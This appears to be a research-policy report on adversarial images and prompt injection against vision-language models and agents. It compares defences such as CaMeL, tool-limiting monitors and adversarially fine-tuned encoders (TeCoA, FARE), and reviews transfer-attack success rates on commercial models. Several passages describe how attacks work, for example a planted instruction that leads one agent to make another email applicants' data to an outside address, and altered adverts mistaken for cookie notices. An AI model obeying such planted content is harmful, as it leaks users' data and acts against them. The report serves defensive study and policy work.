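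Coglianese and Crum would also tighten the rules after known failures by requiring more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results or official approval of the firm's plans. A public demonstration that a captioning tool repeats attackers' links could trigger these stricter rules. But regulators would have to reclassify products as their uses change. If a company lets an assistant that previously read only the company's own documents browse the web, strangers' images can reach the model even though the model has not changed.

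## The case for securing the system around the model

Some security researchers expect vision-language models to remain possible to fool whatever their developers do, and would rather limit what a fooled model can do. Few of them have proposed a law, but one based on their argument would set rules for the product around the model, covering which files the model can open, whom it can message, and whether it can spend money without asking. Most of these duties would fall on the company that deploys the model, because it decides which tools to connect. A product could comply even if its model misread every altered image, as long as the mistakes could not cause a harmful action.

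### Safety depends on the setting

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about AI safety have no answer until someone specifies the setting in which a model operates. One of their examples is a phishing email, which links to a fraudulent page. The text of the email can be harmless, and the model that writes it never sees the linked page, so training cannot teach the model to judge that page. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely instead on email scanners and lists of known fraudulent sites, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

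Their essay is mainly about people who misuse a model. They think the argument also covers adversarial inputs, "though less strongly". It is weaker there because misreading an image is a fault in the model that better training might fix. A model that describes a dog as a bus has the picture it needs to answer correctly, whereas a model that writes a phishing email lacks the context to recognise the misuse. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a direct reply, objects to ruling out either approach in advance, since some safety measures make sense inside the model and others around it.

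For altered images, the position also depends on the premise that nobody can fix the fault reliably. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this kind of argument about a related attack in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. Parameterised queries fixed a similar weakness in databases. David C, the NCSC technical director who wrote the piece, points out that a language model has no boundary between instructions and data for such a fix to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. He calls these models "inherently confusable" and thinks developers may never fully stop the attack.

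An adversarial image exploits a weakness in the vision encoder, but it reaches the language model the same way injected text does, as a stranger's tokens mixed in with the user's question. Much of the NCSC's advice therefore applies to images too. Designers should concentrate on limiting the system's actions with ordinary software, and worry less about keeping out every malicious input. David C's rule of thumb is that when a model processes content from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what its owner would let the stranger do.

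An attack that fools a model does not always make the whole system fail. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks made a car's detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but did not affect the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were included. It also cites an attack in which patches on the road surface made an automated car steer out of its lane. Case-by-case testing is needed to tell whether the rest of a system will compensate for a model's mistake.

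### How CaMeL works

The best-known design of this type is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it builds on a design that Willison had proposed two years earlier. That earlier design uses two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and plans the work, while a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted content.

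Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program: fetch the email, ask the quarantined model for Bob's address, send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address.
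3. The interpreter stores the address and records that it came from the email. The privileged model never sees it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

If the email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox, the instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but the model cannot forward anything and the program contains no such step. An attacker could still make the model return the wrong address. Willison's original design had no defence against that, which is why CaMeL records where each piece of data came from. With images, the quarantined model would be a vision-language model. An altered picture could make it misread an address but could not add a step to the program.

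*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related guarantee. The proof compares a fixed-plan agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks in a set order) with an identical agent whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. Suppose that, as soon as the first agent reads untrusted content, a monitor permanently withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call. The attacker then learns nothing from that agent's messages that the second agent would not also have revealed. The proof assumes, among other things, that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call, but it doesn't depend on how easily the model is fooled.

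That would appeal to a regulator because an inspector could check the monitor and the list of tools without choosing an attack, a perturbation budget or a number of steps. But Dongol notes that a monitor that blocks every call passes trivially, so someone must check separately that the agent can still do its job.

### What it achieves and costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks such as sending email and transferring money, some of them under attack. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing defence, reports that none of 629 attacks in this benchmark succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The competing defence completed 59, and four attacks succeeded against it. A company might well accept four successful attacks in exchange for about twice as many completed tasks, but a rule requiring zero successful attacks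 would rule out that choice.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) extended AgentDojo to teams of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. One test exposed a gap in this protection. An agent summarised job applications from a database that contained a planted instruction, then put the summary into a request to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. A version of CaMeL that kept instructions and data separate between agents cut the success rate to 0.0%. It completed fewer tasks, although the loss tended to shrink with more capable models.

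These results may overstate how well CaMeL works. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or permissions, and that its attackers do not adapt to the defence. Real work is less predictable than this. For example, if a plan tells an agent to fetch sales figures from a web address that has been retired, an agent that cannot revise its plan will keep failing.

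A permitted action can also do harm. In another of their examples, a user asks an agent to pay Joe back for some flowers, and the agent looks up the price online. A policy that checks only the recipient will let the payment through even if an attacker has inflated the amount. An altered photograph of a price tag could have the same effect.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports that a CaMeL-style control did not clearly reduce successful attacks on five models, while a defence inside the model did. The tests covered only the benchmark's own adaptation of CaMeL, so they are better evidence that a copy can easily lose the original's protection than that the original fails. A developer could therefore comply with a law requiring "separation" without protecting the system, as with a law requiring "adversarial training".

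The most relevant test for images is *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which applied the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so it must write out in advance what to do in each situation that might arise. Of 109 tasks that an undefended agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 at least once in five attempts, but a real user would need a way to tell which attempt had worked. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

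Limiting an agent to a planned list of actions gives only partial protection against altered images when its actions depend on what its model sees. A plan might say, "if a cookie notice appears, close it". An attacker who can alter an advertisement so that the vision model mistakes it for a cookie notice can get the agent to click on it without adding any step to the plan.

### Doubts about the threat

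Some earlier sceptics doubted that attackers would bother making faint changes to images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product that attackers could fool only with changes nobody could see, and found no compelling example. Knocking over a stop sign, for instance, would be easier than subtly altering it to crash a self-driving car, an attack researchers often warned about. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car's designers have to plan for missed signs anyway.

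Gilmer and colleagues added that a defence which causes more ordinary mistakes helps attackers who submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. In one comparison they reproduced, a defended classifier was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure treats all mistakes as equally harmful, so the threshold would be lower where an attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake, such as making a model repeat a fraudster's message. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who had also helped write the 2014 explanation of adversarial examples, disagreed in part. He thought the number of errors mattered less than whether attackers could find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models.

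Four years later, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers "use simple tactics" and that companies had therefore given these defences low priority. A white-box attacker calculates gradients from the model's weights. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They also studied about 9,000 web pages that had left a security company's phishing detector unsure in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and others used decades-old tricks. But when they presented the work in 2023, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

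Their argument that attackers will choose the easiest method that works still holds, but the targets have changed. Facebook's spam filter, one of their case studies, had several layers and did not respond instantly, so spammers got little feedback. Many vision-language models, by contrast, contain a published encoder that attackers can study for as long as they like. Fooling a classifier could only make it pick a wrong label, but these models can produce any sentence, and some now operate computers. As late as 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that nobody had documented such an attack, but it concerned network intrusion detectors, whose workings outsiders cannot see.

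In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a realistic case in which an attacker had to keep changes to an image too small to notice. Attacks on honest users partly fit that description, because the picture has to look ordinary. But the recipient has usually never seen the original, so an attacker can often make changes well beyond 4/255 without raising suspicion. The threat is therefore more realistic than it looked in 2018, but a defence against very small changes is a less complete answer to it.

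### When the harm is a false belief

The main objection to relying on the surrounding system is that the answer itself can harm some people. A model with no permissions can still mislead a blind person who asks what a picture shows. Dongol writes that in a two-model design a planted instruction can "only corrupt an answer", but this user relies on that answer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) similarly concedes that a model has to use the data in its reasoning, so the data can still bias it. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude people's overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice from their argument, and accept that for those harms "studying models makes sense".

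Supporters can answer that the system should restrict what the model shows people as well as what it does. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say that once a model has read untrusted content, its output should not pose risks, such as those from embedded links. A captioning tool could remove web addresses from its descriptions or check them against a list of fraudulent sites. It could also make clear that "Please reset your password" is a description of a picture, not a message from the app. These measures would do little about a false claim in a description, such as that someone fell ill after a vaccination.

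A person could check the model's output. Xiang and colleagues treat human judgement as a central part of the design for ambiguous cases. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and Willison recalls that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email when jetlagged. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often people catch a false description of an image. A blind user would need somebody else to look, which defeats the purpose of the tool if it happens for every picture. Asking for help is more realistic with a few high-stakes pictures, such as a medicine label.

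A second source could do some of the checking automatically. Foerster and colleagues tested this with their computer-using agent, first by comparing the vision model's answer with the web page's underlying code. Fake cookie notices in some types of advertisement got past this check. They also used a different model to confirm the answer, but altered pixels got past that check, even when it was set to raise many false alarms. A second source is more useful if the attacker has no influence over it. For example, a pharmacy's records could confirm the details on a medicine label, but the text on a stranger's website can't verify the picture beside it.

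If none of this reduces the risk enough, David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model. Not using one would be hard on blind users, who may have no other way to get an image described.

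## How exposed deployed models are

Schlarmann and Hein attacked a model whose weights anyone could download. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their commercial models secret, so an outsider who wants to mislead their users usually has to rely on a transfer attack, using an image prepared on open models. Transfer attacks often worked in recent tests, which suggests that a requirement would matter for more than just products built on open models. However, the success rate depends heavily on how far the attacker may change the image and on what the testers count as success.

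### Tests on commercial models

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested each multimodal large language model (MLLM) on 1,000 pairs of images. They altered the first image in each pair by up to 16/255 to try to make the model describe it as if it were the second. They prepared the alterations on open vision encoders, then asked commercial models to describe the altered images in no more than 25 words. The attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on average across six commercial models, ranging from 67.2% for GPT-5.4 to 82.2% for Claude Opus 4.8.

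In a repeat of the test on five newer models in August 2026, the attack's average success rate fell to 66.7%. The attack succeeded least often on OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, at rates between 55.7% (GPT-5.6-Luna) and 61.4%. It succeeded 75.6% of the time on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Two other groups got broadly similar results with different attacks at the same budget. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 60.8% on GPT-5.4 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. It shares an author with Jia and colleagues' paper, so it is not fully independent confirmation. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which has no author in common with the other two papers, reports a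 lower rate on GPT-5.4 (44.5%) but 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6. None of these studies covers the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 models.

Newer models are not reliably safer. Wang and colleagues fooled Claude 4.7 more often than Claude 4.6, and Jia and colleagues fooled Gemini 3.7 Flash more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's models did become harder to fool. In Wang and colleagues' test, the attack success rate fell from 92.5% for GPT-4o to 60.8% for GPT-5.4, though it is unclear from the tests whether OpenAI intended this. Letting a model reason before it answers made little difference. When Yuan and colleagues switched on the reasoning modes of three models, success rates changed by less than three percentage points. They suggest that the model has already misread the image when it starts to reason.

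Attacks have also improved quickly. When Jia and colleagues tested attacks on GPT-5.4, one published in 2025 succeeded 21.9% of the time and their own succeeded 67.2% of the time. A model that looks fairly resistant at release can therefore look vulnerable a year later, even if it hasn't changed.

Attackers can prepare these images quickly. Wang and colleagues took about 109 seconds per image on data-centre chips. Attackers also don't have to send anything to the target model while preparing an image, so the company that runs the model gets no warning.

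The results also complicate the argument for protecting widely shared encoders. Yuan and colleagues prepared their images on just three versions of CLIP, and the images still misled commercial models whose designs are undisclosed. When they used only one version, the success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4 and 23% on Claude Opus 4.6. A rule requiring publishers to release a hardened CLIP would protect products that adopted it, but it would do much less for commercial models, because attackers could keep preparing images on the old copies.

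### What counts as success

All of these percentages depend on a judgement about when two descriptions match. In Jia and colleagues' test, the commercial model described both the altered image and the image the attacker wanted it to see. Another model, GPT-4o, rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack counted as successful if the score was at least 0.5.

Yuan and colleagues, who used the same kind of judge, published its instructions. Scores from 0.5 to 0.7 mean that the descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. Scores from 0.8 to 0.9 mean the same subject with closely related descriptions, and 1.0 means nearly identical in meaning. If the attacker wanted "a red bus outside a railway station", for example, "a bus on a city street" might just pass at 0.5. The same attack looks very different as the threshold rises:

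| Minimum score for success | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

The bottom row is too strict a measure of harm. A blind user who is told that a photograph of a dog shows a bus has been misled, even if the attacker wanted the description to say a red bus. The 0.9 threshold is more relevant when an attacker needs the description to include particular details, such as the colour of a pill.

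A threshold of 0.3 can be too lenient. At that threshold, four older attacks were counted as successful 54% to 68% of the time on one open model, Gemma 3, but less than 10% of the time on commercial models. Something about Gemma's descriptions other than the attack probably raised the judge's scores. At 0.5, the same four attacks were counted as successful no more than 1% of the time on the commercial models, so chance resemblance explains very little of the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues report.

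The measure can also understate the problem. If a model's description matches neither image, the attacker has failed to get the result they wanted, but the user still gets a wrong answer.

An attack's reported success rate can depend heavily on the threshold for counting a success. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports that its attack, VISTA, succeeded on GPT-5 97% of the time at a threshold of 0.3, 69% at 0.5 and 28% at 0.8. This version of VISTA sent queries to GPT-5 while preparing each image; a version without queries succeeded 93% of the time at 0.3. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rate of the version with queries fell from 70% to 31% and then 7% at the same thresholds.

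To check the judge, three annotators looked at 300 answers to images from the version without queries and decided whether each matched the attacker's target. By majority vote they counted 77.7% as successes, compared with the judge's 79.3%, and they agreed with it on 93.7% of individual answers. This makes the lower threshold easier to defend, because on these models a score of 0.3 usually meant that the answer had moved to the attacker's subject, even if it left out much of the detail.

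The studies disagree more widely about how often the 2025 attack mentioned above succeeds against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yuan and colleagues measured 77.0% success, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 9.0% with the same budget, threshold and judge. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used only 100 pairs, but chance still cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. The two groups may have prepared their images on different sets of open models.

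Small samples add some uncertainty. Jia and colleagues' attack averaged 85.5% on a set of 100 pairs and 75.0% on the full 1,000. It is safer to conclude that transfer attacks often change how commercial models describe images than to rely on any single percentage.

### Why exact words are harder

The four studies of commercial models all tested whether an attack could change the gist of a description. In Schlarmann and Hein's most worrying example, the attacker made the model repeat a particular sentence, such as a request to reset a password. Without access to the model's weights, this is much harder than changing the gist.

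One reason is that many answers convey the same gist. If the attacker wants the model to see a dog on a beach, then "a brown dog playing in the sand" and "a dog near the sea" will both do. Only one sequence of words counts as an exact match. A language model assigns that sequence the probability

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid \text{image},\, \text{question},\, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

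where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the sentence, so every token has to come out right. Suppose an altered image gives each of eight tokens a 70% chance of coming next once the earlier ones are in place. If the model picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, it will produce the whole sentence only about 6% of the time.

The other reason is that the two attacks depend on different parts of the model. Different encoders have all learned to recognise dogs and beaches, so a change that makes several open encoders register a dog on a beach has a reasonable chance of working on an unfamiliar one. The exact wording of the output depends on the language model behind the encoder, and an attacker can't calculate how each pixel affects a commercial language model's response. Schlarmann and Hein had OpenFlamingo's weights, so they could do that calculation separately for every image.

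In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) compared how often altered images disturb a model's answer with how often they control it. They tried to plant each of seven phrases, including "visit www.example.com" and "tell me your card number", in seven pictures with changes of up to 16/255. They then asked four small open models 15 ordinary questions and compared the answers with those for the unaltered pictures. The wording changed noticeably in 66.4% of 6,615 comparisons, and a judging model rated the change substantial or complete in 46.6%. Only 50 answers (0.756%) contained anything related to the attacker's phrase, and two (0.030%) contained the phrase itself or something very close to it.

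Most of the few successful attacks depended on what the picture showed. In one, the user asked a model to extract the text from a screenshot of computer code, and the answer included the attacker's web address. In another, a model given a shipping bill invented fields for a bank name and an account number, though it never mentioned a card number. Liu and Lao suggest that the attacker's phrase fits more easily into an answer when the image, unlike a photograph of a dog, would already lead the model to read out addresses or account details.

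Liu and Lao's result probably exaggerates how hard it is to make a model produce exact words. They first created one image for each phrase, then used an existing tool, AnyAttack, to transfer its effect to ordinary photographs, and they think this second step lost many of the details. AnyAttack is weak by current standards. When Jia and colleagues tested it on its own, it changed the gist of the output only 1.2% of the time on open models and 0.6% on commercial ones. One of Liu and Lao's four models, BLIP-2, also accounted for a third of the comparisons, and its answers never changed. Without BLIP-2, nearly all the answers changed, and about 1.1% contained something related to the attacker's phrase.

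They also tried their best example, the code screenshot, on GPT-4o. The model reported distortion in the image, read the code correctly and did not give the web address. This was a single trial, and they kept no transcript.

There is good evidence that outsiders can make commercial models misdescribe images, but very little that they can use faint pixel changes to make those models give out a chosen link. This matters for the proposal to secure the system around the model, because removing web addresses from captions does not stop a model from describing a dog as a bus.

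### How realistic the tests are

Schlarmann and Hein warned about changes of 1/255 and 4/255. The main tests on commercial models all allowed changes of up to 16/255, at least four times as large. Yuan and colleagues tested several limits on 100 pairs. Averaged over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, their attack succeeded 4.0% of the time at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255 and 60.0% at 16/255.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack also succeeded much less often at 4/255, even with a lower threshold and queries to the target model. It worked 26% of the time on GPT-5, 11% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Keeping the weights secret therefore seems to give users real protection against the faintest changes, the case that prompted the original recommendation.

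It protects less well against larger changes, which can go unnoticed when the recipient has never seen the original. Slight graininess can look like heavy compression, although it is easier to spot on a clear sky than on a hedge.

The pictures in the tests were also small. Yuan and colleagues and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used images of 224×224 pixels, or about 150,000 colour values, while a 12-megapixel phone photograph has about 36 million. An AI product may shrink a large photograph before encoding it, which blends neighbouring pixels and can weaken the alteration. Liu and Lao list shrinking as one possible reason why BLIP-2 withstood their attack. The results may not hold for large photographs. But an attacker who posts a picture online can choose its size, and small pictures are common on web pages. The strongest attack, by Jia and colleagues, still had average success rates above 58%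 after the images were compressed or filtered.

A more important limitation is that Yuan and colleagues paired their photographs at random, so the attack might have to turn a bird into a fire hydrant. A real attacker would want a deception that suited the situation, such as making a model describe a damaged car for sale as being in good condition. This might be easier, because the original and target pictures would have more in common, or harder, because it depends on a detail. Yuan and colleagues also say that their method is not meant for screenshots full of text, and they leave tasks such as answering questions about an image to later work. We can therefore infer little from their results about medicine labels, or about agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen.

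The questions in the tests were realistic enough for a captioning tool. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried four ways of asking for a description, and success rates on each model varied by no more than three percentage points. But the testers submitted the images themselves, so the tests did not measure whether an attacker could get an image in front of someone else or whether that person would believe the answer.

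### From demonstration to harm

A successful demonstration shows only that an altered image can make a model give a wrong answer. For this to cause harm, an attacker must also have a reason to alter an image and a way to get it to a user's model, and the user must believe the answer and lose something as a result.

In the earlier comparison of drawbacks and benefits, p is the share of incoming images that attackers alter multiplied by the share of those alterations that work. The transfer studies measure only the second share. The earlier figure of 200 ordinary mistakes for each attack stopped applies if every attack would otherwise have worked. If only 75% would have, the figure rises to about 270, and at the 4% that Yuan and colleagues measured for alterations of 4/255, it rises to 5,000.

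The first number is much harder to find. Apruzzese and colleagues searched an incident database and found no adversarial examples, but they did this before vision-language models were in wide use, so their result is weak evidence about those models.

Warnings about threats to businesses do not show how exposed deployed models are, because they can rest on laboratory work alone. For example, *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) opens with a threat to a company's AI agent, but the research it describes is a laboratory test in which altered images got BLIP-2 to break its safety rules.

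A lack of reported attacks would be weak evidence that none had happened. Victims may never suspect an attack, because the false description looks like one of the model's ordinary mistakes, and an attacker whose method works has good reason to keep it secret. If, for illustration, each successful attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 5% chance that none had become public after 3,000 successful attacks.

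A lack of reports would be stronger evidence against some kinds of attack than others. A large fraud that sent thousands of people to the same false website would leave bank records, complaints and the site's address, so investigators would have a good chance of tracing it. An attacker who occasionally changed how a model described one company's products, or one politician's photograph, might leave no trace outside the developer's logs. Developers who keep the images their models receive could search them for such attacks, but outsiders cannot.

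There are also reasons to expect few attacks so far. Liu and Lao argue that someone who wants to deliver a particular message has easier and more reliable options, such as deceiving people directly or putting readable text in the picture. This argument is weaker for attackers who only want to change what a picture seems to show, because readable text might give them away and the newer transfer attacks work well for this purpose. Most of the improvement in those attacks is also very recent, so even a reliable count of past incidents could be a poor predictor of attacks in the next few years.

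The evidence supports some duty to protect users of commercial models that handle images from strangers, particularly where the model's description of an image can itself do harm. It gives less support to a rule for every deployed model, because the attacks' success rates depend heavily on how much the image is changed and there is no good estimate of how often people attempt them.

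## Adversarial fine-tuning: how it works and how much protection it gives

Altered images mislead multimodal models mainly through the vision encoder, so researchers have concentrated their defences there. Few groups could afford to repeat CLIP's original training with an attack at every step, so most gave the finished encoder a short period of adversarial training instead, hoping it would learn to resist attacks without losing its existing abilities. The early methods, TeCoA and FARE, are now mainly of historical interest because newer encoders withstand much stronger attacks, but they show how a defence can do well on one test and still make the model worse for other uses.

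### TeCoA: training against labels

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe TeCoA, by Chengzhi Mao and colleagues, as the only earlier method for making CLIP's vision encoder robust. (Hein, who had called for countermeasures with Schlarmann in 2023, was also an author.) TeCoA uses ImageNet, whose photographs are sorted into 1,000 classes. For each photograph, an attack looks for the change within the budget that does most to make CLIP choose the wrong class. Training then adjusts the encoder to make it choose the right one, by reducing this loss:

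$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,t_y)}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,t_k)}}$$

Here z is the altered photograph, φ(z) is the image encoder's vector for it, and t_k is the text encoder's vector for "a photo of a" followed by the name of class k. The loss falls as φ(z) turns towards t_y, the vector for the correct class y, and away from the vectors for the other 999 classes.

After adversarial fine-tuning at 4/255, CLIP's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs was 75.2%, slightly above the original model's 74.9%. But its average accuracy on 13 other image collections fell from 73.1% to 54.2%. Its accuracy in identifying car models fell from 77.9% to 37.9%, and in identifying flower species from 79.2% to 38.4%.

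One reason is that the loss compares each picture only with ImageNet's class names, so the encoder can lose distinctions that those classes don't need. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that TeCoA pulls many different pictures towards a single phrase, whereas CLIP originally learned to match each picture with its own caption. If training pulls every picture of a dog towards "a photo of a dog", the encoder is less likely to keep a sleeping dog distinct from one chasing a ball, a difference that a captioning tool needs. They propose fine-tuning on a million captioned pictures from the web instead, and tested this on image classification.

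The loss also ignores the length of the encoder's vectors, because a cosine depends only on the angle between them. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so they have the same TeCoA loss. LLaVA's connector produces different outputs for them, so a change in length can give the language model visual tokens unlike any it was trained on. Retraining the connector could correct for the change in length, but it could not restore distinctions that the encoder no longer makes.

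When Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA-1.5's encoder with the TeCoA version trained at 4/255, the model's COCO caption score on clean images fell from 115.5 to 88.3.

### FARE: staying close to the original

FARE, the method that Schlarmann and colleagues proposed, does not use labels or text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder for reference and trains a second copy to reduce this loss:

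$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The attack searches for an altered version of a picture whose encoding, in the copy being trained, is as far as possible from the original CLIP's encoding of the unaltered picture. Training then adjusts the copy to bring the two encodings closer together. An altered picture of a dog should end up with nearly the same encoding that the original CLIP gave the unaltered one.

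The same loss also keeps the encodings of ordinary pictures close to the original ones. The unaltered picture is among the versions the attack searches over, so its new encoding can never be further from the old one than the loss allows. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. The connector and the language model were trained on the original CLIP's output, and the new encoder's output is very similar.

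Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that this preserves how CLIP matches images with text. If a picture's encoding moves by a distance d, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2d/ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the original or the shifted encoding, whichever is longer. A shift of 5% of that length can therefore change the similarity by at most 0.1. The bound holds for every possible caption, whereas TeCoA's training covers only ImageNet's classes.

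In practice the loss stays above zero. On 500 ImageNet photographs, attacks at 4/255 moved the original CLIP's encodings by an average squared distance of 903.8. After FARE fine-tuning at 4/255, the average squared distance between the encodings of attacked photographs and the original CLIP's encodings of the unaltered ones was 81.9. Fine-tuning alone moved the encodings of unaltered photographs by 47.6 with FARE and 292.7 with TeCoA.

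CLIP produces a vector for each patch of an image and one more that summarises the whole image. FARE's loss covers only the summary vector, but LLaVA uses the patch vectors. Early experiments suggested that including the patch vectors in the loss would use more memory for no benefit. The mathematical argument for swapping encoders therefore doesn't strictly apply to LLaVA, and the case for doing so there rests on test results.

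### What FARE achieved in LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. They attacked 500 of the pictures, assuming the attacker had the model's weights. They ran 100 attack steps against each of the five most common human answers, at low numerical precision to save time. If the model still answered correctly, they attacked again at higher precision, and then tried to force the answers "Maybe" and "Word". The number after each method's name below is the largest pixel change allowed in training, in units of 1/255, so FARE2 trained at 2/255.

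| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Accuracy on clean images | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA4 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE2 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| FARE4 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

FARE4 is far better than no defence, but at 4/255 the attack still cut its accuracy by more than half. TeCoA4 resisted the attack slightly better, but FARE4 answered about five more questions per 100 correctly when there was no attack. On COCO captions, FARE4 beat TeCoA4 both on clean images and under attack.

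Fine-tuning gave much more protection when the attacker wanted the model to produce particular words. Schlarmann and colleagues chose six sentences, including an instruction to visit a web address and a false claim about a stock market crash. For each sentence, they altered 25 pictures to try to make the model output it, using 10,000 attack steps. Every attempt worked against the original CLIP, even at 2/255. At 4/255, three of the 150 attempts worked against FARE2 and none against FARE4. No successes in 150 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

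The paper's abstract goes further and says that such attacks are "no longer possible" with the new encoder. That claim is too strong, because most targeted attacks succeeded when Malik and colleagues later ran them at 8/255, twice the maximum perturbation used to train FARE4.

FARE also stopped images prepared on an undefended model. Pictures altered at 4/255 to fool OpenFlamingo cut the caption score of an undefended LLaVA to 25.5, but LLaVA with FARE4 scored 108.8, about its normal level. A company that switched to a FARE encoder would so be safe from many images already in circulation, at least at that budget. The protection would weaken once attackers knew which encoder the company used, because they could then prepare images on FARE's public weights. In that case, the figures in the table would be the better guide to how much protection remained.

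Those figures depend on the attack used to test the model. On 200 COCO pictures altered at 4/255, the same OpenFlamingo model with FARE4 scored 55.6 under the attack that Schlarmann and Hein used in 2023, but 21.7 under the newer attack. The newer attack was also faster, taking 40 minutes on average instead of about five hours.

### Attempts to improve on FARE

Later methods also produce an encoder that developers can swap in, but they train it differently. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) puts captions back into the training. Its loss includes FARE's loss and a term that pulls an altered picture's encoding towards the picture's own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption.

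The gain was small. At 4/255, LLaVA scored 48.1 on COCO with the new method and 45.2 with FARE, and its VQAv2 accuracy was 34.5% with the new method and 33.0% with FARE. Scores on clean pictures were slightly lower than FARE's. The new method did better on five of the six test sets, so the improvement is probably real, but with 1,000 pictures from each set, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. Both encoders were also trained on COCO, which makes their COCO scores a weaker test of performance on unfamiliar pictures.

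*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger improvement. The method uses preference optimisation, a technique developers use to make a language model favour some answers over others. A small vision-language model describes a clean picture and an altered copy. Training makes the first description more likely and the second less likely. It also rewards the model for describing the altered copy correctly. Only the encoder changes, and the researchers then move it into a larger model.

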